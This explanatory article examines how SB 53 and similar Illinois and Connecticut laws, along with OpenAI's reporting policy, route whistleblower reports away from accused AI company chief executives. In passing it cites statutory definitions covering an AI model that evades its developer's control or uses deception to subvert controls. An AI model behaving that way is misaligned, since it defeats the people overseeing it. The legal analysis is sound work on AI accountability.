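# Withholding whistleblower reports from the officers and directors they accuse

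## Why a report about a chief executive needs a separate route

Many companies let employees report wrongdoing through an internal channel, often a telephone hotline or a web form. Company staff investigate the reports and pass the results to the senior executives and the board. Some laws and company policies make an exception, called a carve-out, that keeps a report from any senior executive or board member it accuses. California included a carve-out in SB 53, its 2025 law on large AI developers. Illinois has copied it, and Connecticut has its own version.

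Staff can easily withhold a report from an accused department head by leaving one name off the distribution list and changing nothing else. Withholding a report from an accused chief executive is much harder, because the staff who would have to do it work for that person.

### Who hears a report

Officers are the senior executives who run part or all of a company, such as the chief executive or the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer). Directors are the members of the board, which appoints the chief executive and can remove them. Chief executives are usually both officers and directors. Independent directors are not executives and have no close ties to the executives.

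A board's audit committee oversees the accounts and, at many companies, the hotline. US stock-exchange rules allow only independent directors on a listed company's audit committee, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires that committee to set up a procedure for anonymous employee complaints about accounting and auditing. The Act does not require the procedure to cover a complaint that an AI model is dangerous.

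A board can also form a special committee for a single matter in which the chief executive has a personal interest. SpaceX and Tesla both did so in 2026 when they began to discuss a merger, because Elon Musk runs both companies and would otherwise have negotiated for both. According to Business Standard's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, two SpaceX directors and three Tesla directors guide the committees, which have hired their own banks as advisers. A report about a chief executive creates a similar conflict of interest, but it is harder to manage in one respect, because the investigation may have to begin without the chief executive's knowledge. Musk knew about the merger talks and confirmed the committees himself on an earnings call.

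Between the employee who makes a report (the reporter, whether named or anonymous) and the board stand the handling staff. These are the compliance, legal, security and personnel staff who receive, sort and investigate reports. Companies differ in the details, but a typical report travels roughly like this:

1. The reporter files it through the hotline, which an outside vendor may operate.
2. A compliance officer reads it, judges how serious it is and assigns it to an investigator.
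3. The investigator interviews people and collects documents and messages, often with help from the security staff who control access to them.
4. The general counsel or the head of compliance reviews the findings, proposes a remedy and tells the chief executive about serious cases.
5. The audit committee or the full board receives a summary, commonly once a quarter.

### What goes wrong when the accused is at the top

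Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests new models for dangerous capabilities. The company has promised in a published safety policy to finish certain tests before releasing a model. The engineer files a report because she believes the chief executive ordered a release without those tests and then told the public they had been done.

The compliance officer who opens a report about the chief executive works for the general counsel, who works for the chief executive. The investigator needs the chief executive's messages to check the claim, and the staff who can retrieve them also work for the chief executive. The findings then go to a board on which he has a seat. Under the ordinary procedure, the accused leader (the officer or director whom the report accuses) therefore sees the report, perhaps at step 4 and certainly by step 5, even if nobody breaks a rule or acts in bad faith.

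An accused chief executive has four advantages over an accused employee lower down:

1. A chief executive usually has a seat on the board that would receive the report.
2. A chief executive has power over the handling staff, whose pay, promotion and dismissal he or she can decide directly or through the general counsel.
3. A chief executive often knows the company's people and projects well enough to guess who wrote an anonymous report.
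4. A chief executive has influence over fellow directors, who may owe him or her their seats and who rely on management for most of what they know about the company.

A carve-out determines who receives a copy of the report, but on its own it does not change the chief executive's authority over the staff, knowledge of the company or standing with the directors.

### Which chief executives sit on their own boards

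At the five AI companies that matter most here, all of them do, or did when the position was last clear.

Musk is the extreme case. In February 2026 he merged xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, into his rocket company SpaceX, as Lagatta reported in *Elon Musk merges SpaceX, xAI to build space data centers*. A report about xAI's leadership that went to the top of the group would now reach SpaceX's board. On the eve of SpaceX's stock-market listing, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that after the listing Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman of the board, with more than 82 percent of the votes. That is enough to choose every director in an ordinary shareholder vote, so the independent directors who might investigate him would hold their seats with his consent.

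Mark Zuckerberg has been both chairman and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, since before its 2012 listing, and he too has held a majority of the votes. Sundar Pichai joined the board of Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, in 2017. Sam Altman rejoined the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in March 2024, some months after the previous board dismissed and then reinstated him. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and has served as a director. These four descriptions are as of 2025, and boards change. Anthropic's board may have changed around the company's listing, which Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, places in November 2026.

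The head of a laboratory need not have a board seat. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind in 2025 without being a director of its parent company, Alphabet. A report about him could therefore go to Alphabet's board without automatically reaching him. That was not true of a report about Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, because he was also a director.

### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it concerns disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of the state's Labor Code.

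"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in that chapter. As the definitions on FindLaw, a legal information site, set out, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

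- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity and the output of information that is already public in much the same form do not count. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

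Section 1107.1 requires a large developer to give certain employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act's transparency rules. The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The carve-out for accused officers and directors is an exception to this quarterly duty. The reporter need not use the internal process, since the same section also protects certain disclosures to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

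The engineer's report would fit this channel well. A company breaks the Act if it departs from its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and she alleges both. A company's leaders tend to make or approve decisions to release a model and public statements about its safety. Reports under SB 53 are therefore more likely to accuse a leader than complaints about expense claims are, and the law should provide for reports that accuse the chief executive.

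The channel is open to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) that leads to injury or property loss, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls also counts if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

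It is uncertain how many people this covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the possible readings. A broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could be a substantial share of a company's staff, while a narrow one would include only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Both readings exclude contractors, unless a court treats a long-term contractor as an employee. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill.

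Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that whistleblowing should not have to wait for such dramatic events. She is right that the definition excludes many well-informed people, including consultants and external auditors, but she overstates the requirements for the employees it does cover. Their jobs qualify them, whether or not an incident has happened, and the deception category, which her list of incidents omits, requires no injury or damage.

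### Which companies must provide the channel

Only a "large frontier developer" must provide the internal channel. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's full text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, sets two conditions for being one. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

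On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That count is now too low. It was probably too low at the time as well, because it relied on public information and companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, identifies itself as the framework that the Californian Act requires. Anthropic took the same position before the Act came into force, when it wrote of "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and named its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document it would use to comply. A company has little reason to accept these duties if it thinks they do not apply to it, so Anthropic belongs on the list even without a published figure for its training runs.

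xAI passes the computing test comfortably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated the training of its Grok 4 model at about 5×10^26 operations, five times the threshold and the largest run then known. Revenue was the reason to leave xAI out in January, and the merger has all but removed it. SpaceX has defence contracts worth billions of dollars and sells satellite internet to millions of customers, and an affiliate's revenue counts. (One could argue that xAI qualified even earlier, because the Act treats companies under common control as affiliates and Musk ran both.) Any doubt about which year's revenue to use should end in January 2027, when the test turns to 2026.

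Google and Meta are probably covered. Both have far more than $500 million in revenue, so it depends on how much computing power they used to train their models. Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI observes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have issued a separate document for SB 53, and reads parts of the framework as Google's way of meeting its regulatory obligations. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a stricter framework alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model. These policies are consistent with both companies being covered, but companies can publish such policies voluntarily, and neither company's policy establishes how large its training runs were.

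Brookings, a think tank, gives a longer list of five to eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its estimate deserves little weight because the same analysis puts the computing threshold several orders of magnitude above any current training run. That claim would mean the Act covers no one, and Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 contradicts it.

The safest reading for late 2026 is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's parent must provide the channel, and that Google and Meta very likely must too. The definitions may change, because California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update them.

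## What SB 53 and the laws modelled on it say

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to share the "disclosures and responses" of its internal process with its officers and directors at least once each quarter, under Labor Code section 1107.1(e)(2)(A). Subparagraph (B) adds a one-sentence exception. If a covered employee "has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director" in one of those documents, "subparagraph (A) shall not apply with respect to that officer or director".

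### The wording, phrase by phrase

Subparagraph (B) refers to an employee who alleges wrongdoing "in a disclosure or response". A disclosure is the employee's report, but a response sounds like something the company writes, such as the monthly update. The drafters may have been careless, or they may have meant to include an employee's answer to an investigator's question. The second reading is more useful. An engineer might first report only that a test result is missing, and name the chief executive three weeks later when the investigator asks who removed it. Under that reading, the carve-out would apply once she named him, although he might already have seen her first message.

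Both subparagraphs cover only documents from the internal process. According to the text on FindLaw, section 1107.1 also protects an employee who reports to her manager, or to a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The quarterly duty does not extend to those conversations, so the carve-out doesn't either. An engineer who emails her manager instead of using the company's web form may be protected against retaliation, but the carve-out does not cover her email.

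The better reading of "officers and directors" is that every officer and director must receive the reports unless subparagraph (B) removes them. Because the phrase lacks the word "all", a company might argue that it need only tell some of them, such as the audit committee. But a company that could choose its recipients freely would never need an exception for the accused. The duty and the exception cover only officers and directors "of the large frontier developer", so if a subsidiary trains the models and counts as the developer, neither applies to a director who sits only on the parent company's board.

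A requirement to share reports "at least once each quarter" may still allow long delays. A company that shares its reports on 10 January and again on 30 June has shared once in each of the first two quarters, but an engineer who files on 11 January could wait more than five months before any director has to see her report. The text does not make clear whether the company must share a January report by the end of March.

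"Has alleged" requires an accusation but no proof, and the accusation must come from a covered employee. Early drafts also counted contractors, board members and corporate officers as whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the group. As written, the carve-out does not apply when a director accuses the chief executive through the internal process. Because a company cannot tell whether an anonymous reporter is a covered employee, a careful company will treat every anonymous accusation as if it came from one.

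Taken literally, subparagraph (B) is also broader than it needs to be. Once an employee accused the chief executive, for example, the company would have no duty under subparagraph (A) to show him any report on any subject, and nothing in the text restores that duty if an investigation clears him. Legislators probably meant the exception to cover only the report that accuses him.

### Whether the company may still show the report to the accused

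Subparagraph (A) requires the company to share whistleblower reports with its officers and directors, and subparagraph (B) removes that duty for an officer or director accused in a report. Neither forbids the company from sharing the report with the accused person anyway. Similarly, a rule that staff must attend a meeting unless they are on leave doesn't stop someone on leave from attending.

The rest of the bill supports this reading, because its drafters wrote prohibitions and confidentiality rules where they wanted them and put none in subparagraph (B). Developers "shall not make" materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General must leave out of an annual report anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on the internal use of models to staff with "a specific need to know". The California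 Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a similar rule in California's older law on the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which requires officials to hold the caller's identity in confidence during the initial review.

The legislative history adds little. The Senate committee described a duty to share reports with officers and directors "except as to any officer or director accused of wrongdoing", which also sounds like an exception to a duty. Its analysis dates from April 2025, so the exception was in the bill months before the September amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text, summarizes the bill in 34 numbered points, the last of which describes the anonymous process and the monthly updates but omits both the quarterly sharing and the exception. Luskin,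 writing after the bill passed, restates the exception without calling it a ban.

The case for a ban rests on the law's purpose. Section 5 of SB 53 requires courts to construe the law liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the Senate committee said one purpose was to make the people closest to the technology comfortable raising concerns. A company gains almost nothing from being excused from telling its own chief executive about a report. The exception makes sense as protection for whistleblowers and investigators, but it protects them poorly if the company can share the report whenever it likes.

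This argument has force, but the exception still has a use on the narrower reading. Without it, a compliance officer who withheld a report from the chief executive would put the company in breach of the quarterly duty. The exception lets her refuse his request and point out that the law does not entitle him to a copy, but it does not stop a compliance officer who wants to please him from handing the report over.

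The narrower reading of subparagraph (B) is more convincing. Liberal construction helps a court choose between meanings the words allow, and "shall not apply" does not easily mean "must not share". The argument from purpose is stronger when applied to the section's separate requirement that the internal process be "reasonable". LawAI criticizes the law for leaving that word undefined, and warns that employees may stay silent if the channel belongs to an executive who could be the subject of a report. A company would struggle to defend its process as reasonable if it routinely forwarded accusations to the people accused, but it would have a much better case if it showed the chief executive the allegations at the end of an investigation, to hear his answer.

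A court could therefore find that a company broke the law by showing the report to the officer or director it accuses, but the court would probably have to look at the whole process and the timing. A whistleblower cannot be sure in advance, from the text, whether the company may tell that person.

### What the text leaves open

Even a company that wants to keep the accused out has to settle several matters for itself.

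- **Who decides that a report alleges wrongdoing?** The section gives nobody this job, so it falls to the handling staff. "Leadership knew the risks and released the model anyway" could be an accusation or a complaint about strategy. The staff do not have to ask the reporter which she meant, consult an outside lawyer or record their reasons.
- **Does an unnamed leader count?** Subparagraph (B) requires an allegation against an officer or director, and it does not require a name. "The person who signed the release form" is enough to identify someone. "Somebody on the executive team" is not. If the team has eight members, the company can leave out all eight, try to find out who is meant before it shares the report, or leave out nobody. The words "that officer or director" suggest an identifiable person, so leaving out nobody is probably lawful.
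- **What if the report accuses most of the board?** The section sets no minimum number of recipients. If a report accuses four of seven directors, the other three receive it. If it accuses every officer and director, the quarterly duty has nobody left to benefit, and the company can comply without telling anyone at the top.
- **Who receives the report instead?** The section provides no substitute, such as an outside lawyer or a state official. A covered employee may take the matter to the Attorney General's hotline, but the company does not have to send it there.
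- **May the accused leader's subordinates see it?** Many of them must. Subparagraph (A) still applies to every officer whom the report does not accuse, including those whom the chief executive hired and can dismiss.

The last of these gaps is the most serious. If an employee accuses the chief executive, the company must by law give the report to the general counsel and the finance chief within the quarter. Both probably work for him, and both may have helped with the decision the employee is reporting. The section doesn't require them to keep the report from him. LawAI considers quarterly sharing the most important feature of the internal channel, because it gives the board a view of employees' concerns and a check on the channel. That is a fair point about directors, but the same sentence of the law also sends the report to the accused leader's closest colleagues.

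### How Illinois and Connecticut changed the wording

Section 20(e) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) repeats California's two subparagraphs, changing only the cross-references. The points above about the missing ban, the undefined wrongdoing and the duty to tell subordinates therefore apply to Illinois too.

The Illinois channel will eventually accept more kinds of report than California's, because an employee can use it for any violation of the Act and the Act contains more duties than SB 53. From 2028, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for it. An employee could then report, for example, that the chief executive hid documents from the auditor. California's legislators removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 before they passed it. But the Illinois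 duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins only on 1 January 2028, so until then an employee cannot report a breach of it as a violation of the Act.

The Illinois law may also contain a copying error. Both states exempt covered employees' reports held by officials from public-records requests, which an accused leader might otherwise use to obtain a report. The Illinois exemption refers to reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 concerns the Act's relationship to other laws. A court would probably understand what legislators meant, but whistleblowers should not have to rely on that.

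The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or SB 5, bans sharing a covered employee's report with any officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing: "neither such report nor any reasonable update" may go to that person. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law on 27 May 2026. The section took effect on 1 October 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up the internal process.

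Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) says that accused officers and directors "may not receive or review" the reports. "Receive" is accurate, but "review" goes beyond the text, which only forbids sharing the reports with them. An accused chief executive who found the report on an unsecured drive and read it would not have broken this rule, though the company might have to explain how the report got there.

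The ban has an advantage over California's text that the firm's summary does not highlight. The Act forbids sharing but does not specify who is bound, so the ban plausibly covers a general counsel who properly receives the report and then passes it to the chief executive. California's text does not restrict what an unaccused officer does with a report after receiving it.

Connecticut's ban covers the report and the updates but does not mention interview notes, draft findings or the investigator's final memorandum, any of which could reveal the accusation. It applies when the employee makes the accusation in the report itself, whereas California's also covers an accusation made in a "response". A Connecticut reporter who first names the chief executive in a follow-up message would therefore be safer filing a second report. The ban also has no end date. Investigators will usually have to question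 the accused person at some point, and they can do so without handing over the report, but a precise question about a missing test result will reveal much of what it contains.

An earlier draft of Connecticut's Act would have withheld more. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the April version, under which a developer would have compiled a quarterly report on everything employees had submitted in the previous quarter. If any submission accused a director, the developer could not have sent that director the quarterly report. This would have settled California's uncertainty about timing, but a chief executive who usually received the report and then missed one could infer that somebody had accused him. The final Act withholds only the accusing report and its updates, so he can still receive the rest and may not notice a gap.

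The same draft required developers to investigate each report and eliminate any danger they confirmed. The final Act dropped both duties. Like California's law, it requires a developer to tell the whistleblower the status of an investigation but does not expressly require the developer to investigate.

New York's RAISE Act has no version of this rule. It leaves AI employees to rely on the state's existing whistleblower law, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

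### The wider test in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had used different words a year earlier in *SB 1047*, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to share each report and response at least quarterly with the officers and directors "whose acts or omissions are not implicated" by the report.

This test is wider than SB 53's in three ways. It includes omissions, so it would have kept a report from a director who should have asked for a test result and did not. It depends on what the report reveals, whereas SB 53 requires the reporter to allege wrongdoing. A reporter who described events without saying who was to blame could therefore have kept the responsible leaders from receiving a copy under the quarterly duty. The test would also have applied to reports from contractors' staff, whom SB 53 excludes.

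SB 1047 did not ban sharing reports with implicated leaders either. It specified who had to receive the report and set no rules about anyone else. Its wider test would also have been harder for the staff handling reports to apply than one based on accusation, because they would have had to work out from the facts which leaders were implicated, often before anyone had investigated.

### A failed evaluation left out of a published report

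In a variation on the earlier example of the engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities, the company does run the test. The model fails by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the chief executive orders staff to leave the result out of the report published with the model. The board has seven members, including him. The company's five other officers all work for him, and none of them is on the board.

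Her report qualifies for California's channel if the test was part of the company's published framework. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk under that framework and their results. The summary can omit minor tests, but if it omits a failure on weapons assistance, it does not summarize the results. The omission also breaks a second rule if it makes the published report materially misleading about catastrophic risk. Statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt from that rule, but an order to conceal a known failure is hard to describe that way.

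He has a better defence if he can present the omission as a redaction. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and details of a biological-weapons test could easily qualify. But the developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. An omission that the document does not disclose does not meet these conditions.

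The result would differ if the test had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If the model had failed a test of whether it gives individual users bad medical advice, the company might have behaved badly by hiding the failure, but it would not have broken this part of the Act unless its framework covered the test.

If the company used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report. It would instead send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Leaving a failed assessment out of that summary would also be a violation, but fewer people would be able to notice it.

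The engineer can report before any harm occurs, because omitting a failed test is a violation on the day the company publishes. The San Francisco Public Press claims that the law protects employees only after an injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe, but the list of critical safety incidents only determines which employees are covered.

A good-faith belief is enough for her to use the channel, even if she turns out to be wrong (for example, if the company repeated the test with better safeguards and the model passed). LawAI points out that she would need more for protection against retaliation, which requires "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation or danger.

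The engineer's report alleges wrongdoing by the chief executive, who is both an officer and a director, so under the carve-out the company has no duty to share it with him in either role. The company must still share it with the six other directors and the five other officers. Those five officers depend on him for their jobs. The company must give the engineer her first update after a month, possibly before any director has seen the report.

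Now suppose she attaches, without comment, minutes showing that three other directors, who form the board's safety committee, saw the failed result and approved the published report. Under SB 53 she might not have alleged wrongdoing by those three, in which case the company would still send them her report. Under SB 1047 the minutes would have implicated them, leaving only three directors on the list. If the minutes showed that the whole board had approved the omission, no director would have been entitled to the report, and SB 1047 named no one to receive it in the board's place.

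Connecticut's channel might not cover her report. It is for activities that pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and the state has no equivalent of California's transparency duties for a company to break. She can report the release of the model as a danger because the failed test concerned biological weapons. If the model had instead failed a test of whether it could evade its developer's control, she might not be able to report the release. The April draft counted evading control as a type of catastrophic risk, as California does, but the final Act does not. She would have to show that a model outside human control could cause one of the remaining harms, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Connecticut has the strongest ban, but it applies only to reports that qualify for the state's channel, which is the narrowest.

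### Other accusations against the same chief executive

Whether an accusation qualifies depends little on how serious it is. The table shows the likely result for the omitted test and three variations, and the reasons for the variations follow.

| Accusation against the chief executive | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| He had a failed safety test left out of the published report | Yes, if the test assessed catastrophic risk under the company's framework | Only if the release itself poses a qualifying danger |
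| He directed staff to attack a rival with a model | Usually only if it broke the company's framework | Usually not |
| He steered a contract to a firm he owns | No | No |
| He falsely told the public that a model had passed its safety tests | Yes, if the statement is material and concerns catastrophic risk or the framework | Only if the model itself poses a qualifying danger |

Suppose the chief executive orders staff to use a model to shut down a rival's data centres. The staff approve each step, and the attack causes $2 billion in damage. That damage exceeds the financial threshold for a catastrophic risk, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI concludes that an attack a human directs a model to carry out falls outside the definition, however large the attack.

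That conclusion is right for this example but too broad as a general rule, because directing a model is different from supervising it. If the chief executive gave one instruction on Friday and nobody looked at the model again until Monday, a court could find that the model had acted without meaningful oversight, even though a human started the attack. The oversight condition also applies only to cyberattacks and to crimes such as murder and theft. A model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon can present a catastrophic risk no matter how closely a human directs it.

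Legislators seem to have chosen this limit deliberately, or at least to have seen the alternative. The version of the bill that the Senate committee analysed in April 2025 listed a cyberattack as a source of "critical risk" with no condition about human involvement, and required only "limited human intervention" for other crimes. The final law requires that both occur without meaningful oversight. Connecticut has the same condition, but also defines a cyberattack as one that impairs the integrity or availability of data or systems, so quietly copying a rival's files would have to qualify as theft to be covered.

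The supervised attack might still breach the company's own framework, which must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. If the framework forbids using the most capable models for offensive cyber work without the security team's approval, and the chief executive went ahead without it, the company has failed to comply with its framework and the engineer can report that. But the Act requires frameworks to address only catastrophic risk as it defines the term, and it leaves most of the detail to the company, so the framework may contain no rule that the attack broke.

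The engineer would still have options, because section 1107.1 leaves California's general whistleblower law intact. That law protects employees who report violations of law to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can investigate. But unlike an employee who reports a missing paragraph in a published document, she would have no legal right to an anonymous internal channel for her accusation, or to the carve-out that withholds reports from the officers and directors they accuse.

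A chief executive who engages in self-dealing, for example by awarding a computing contract to a company he secretly owns, may have cheated the shareholders, but he has not created a catastrophic risk or broken a transparency rule. SB 1047's channel would have covered the deal if it was illegal, because it was open to reports of violations of "any other law". Under current law the Attorney General's hotline is a better fit, because it takes calls about companies that breach their fiduciary duties (their duties of loyalty and care) to shareholders. A contract that affects safety testing is an exception. If the chief executive hired his own firm to test a model and the transparency report described it as an independent evaluator, that statement could be materially misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

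A false public statement can be a reportable violation. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the developer's management of it, and a large developer's compliance with its framework. The ban also covers statements made outside official documents. If the chief executive says in an interview that a model passed every biological-weapons test when it failed two, the engineer can report it. Because the ban applies to the developer, the company might argue that he spoke only for himself, but a chief executive who publicly describes his company's test results is very likely speaking for the company. A lie about revenue, or about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health, would not qualify.

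Real complaints often mix these categories, and the section's wording helps the reporter when they do. A report must concern certain subjects to enter the channel, but the carve-out applies if it alleges "wrongdoing" by a leader, and the section does not limit that word to the same subjects. If she reports the omitted test and the secret contract together, both accusations are in a report that the company has no duty to show the chief executive. The staff handling her report could undo this by splitting it in two and sending the part about the contract through the company's ordinary procedure, which the section does not prohibit.

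## How AI companies' policies route a report about a leader

SB 53 leaves each company to decide who handles an accusation against its chief executive, so an employee who wants to make one has to check the company's own policy. That policy is often available only inside the company. By late January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their policies on internal reports, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI employees who want to raise concerns.

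Neither company has published a rule that keeps a report from an accused chief executive, but their policies give some indication of where such a report would go.

### A misconduct report at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January, eleven days after SB 53 took effect. The policy covers interns, contractors and other outside workers as well as employees, so more people can use it than SB 53 requires. They can take a report of misconduct to a manager, to the compliance, legal, personnel or security staff, or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and which the Compliance team runs. The report then goes through these steps:

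1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. Staff check for conflicts of interest and assign the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal.
3. OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.
4. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company policy.
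5. The investigator discusses the findings with partners such as HR, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action".
6. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter, and normally gives an update within 30 days of the report.

This works well enough for most accused leaders. If the report accuses the head of a research division, the conflict check should rule out an investigator who works for him, and the findings go to his supervisor.

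If a report accuses the chief executive, the conflict check would have to rule out every team on the list, because they all ultimately work for him. The policy has no instructions for that case. A careful compliance officer would hire an outside law firm or hand the matter to the Audit Committee. The policy doesn't prohibit either step, but it doesn't require one, so she would have to decide herself how to handle a report about her boss's boss.

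It is also unclear who "the appropriate manager" of a chief executive is. The most sensible reading is that this means the board, since only the board can dismiss him. But few people would call a board a manager, and the policy doesn't mention the board at this step, so an investigator could instead take the findings to the general counsel, who works for the accused. The investigator should already have decided by then whether a violation occurred, but the general counsel would still have a say in the company's response.

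The confidentiality rule in OpenAI's policy comes closest to a carve-out. OpenAI shares what a reporter tells it, including names, only with a limited number of people on a "strict need-to-know basis". An accused chief executive does not need to know about a report while investigators are still collecting documents, so a compliance officer could cite this rule to refuse him access. The executive could reply that he needs to know about any serious legal risk to the company. The policy doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't define who needs to know.

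Employees in the European Union have somewhat better protection. In an appendix for EU countries, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone beyond "authorized personnel" unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. A detailed report often reveals who wrote it, so this promise could stop staff from forwarding the report. But the appendix does not say who is authorized, or whether a chief executive could authorize himself.

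### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The previous version, a three-page policy that OpenAI (2024) published that October, gave the legal department a larger role. The department had a dedicated email address for concerns and handled questions about the policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized this arrangement in December 2025 because the lawyers who received a complaint would also have to respond to it on the company's behalf. The 2026 version gives the central role to Compliance. That is an improvement if Compliance is independent of the legal department, but the policy doesn't specify whom the head of Compliance reports to.

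OpenAI's older wording was arguably better for notifying the board. In 2024 the company said that it followed a process for escalating "certain categories of concerns directly to the Audit Committee". It did not list the categories, but a rule like this can cover every accusation against a senior executive, and staff can then apply it without judging how serious the accusation is. Under the 2026 wording they have to make that judgement, and even a serious allegation only "may" go to the committee. OpenAI (2026) also used "may" when announcing the revision. The company might still use its list of categories internally.

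The revision also dropped a sentence that prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. It still includes a general ban on retaliation and says that OpenAI has no access to the metadata of anonymous reports.

### The separate route for safety concerns

OpenAI treats an "AI Safety Concern" differently from misconduct. Compliance and subject-matter experts review the concern to check whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If satisfied, they can conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the company has handled properly. Otherwise they may escalate it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

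This is a reasonable way to handle an honest disagreement about risk. If a researcher thinks a model needs another month of testing and her managers disagree, there is nobody to investigate, but the people in charge should hear her argument.

This process handles an accusation against the chief executive poorly. Suppose OpenAI's policy applied to the earlier example of the engineer whose chief executive ordered staff to leave a failed biological-weapons test out of a published report. A reviewer who asks whether the right person made the decision may well answer yes, because nobody in management is more senior. If the reviewer has doubts and escalates the matter to "senior leadership", it goes to the accused or his closest colleagues. Of the three destinations, only the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board.

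The engineer's report could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats violations of AI safety law and *intentional* violations of its safety policies as misconduct. But it lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its main policy on severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern. So if staff skipped a required test on purpose, that is misconduct, but if they forgot it, it is probably a safety concern. Someone in Compliance has to choose the category before anyone has established what happened.

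The engineer can improve her chances by explicitly alleging a violation of law. If she writes that the company has published a misleading report, that this violates SB 53 and that the chief executive ordered it, she has alleged what OpenAI defines as misconduct, which clearly calls for an investigation. If she describes the same facts only as a worry about an untested model, she has raised a safety concern, which does not clearly call for one.

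### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

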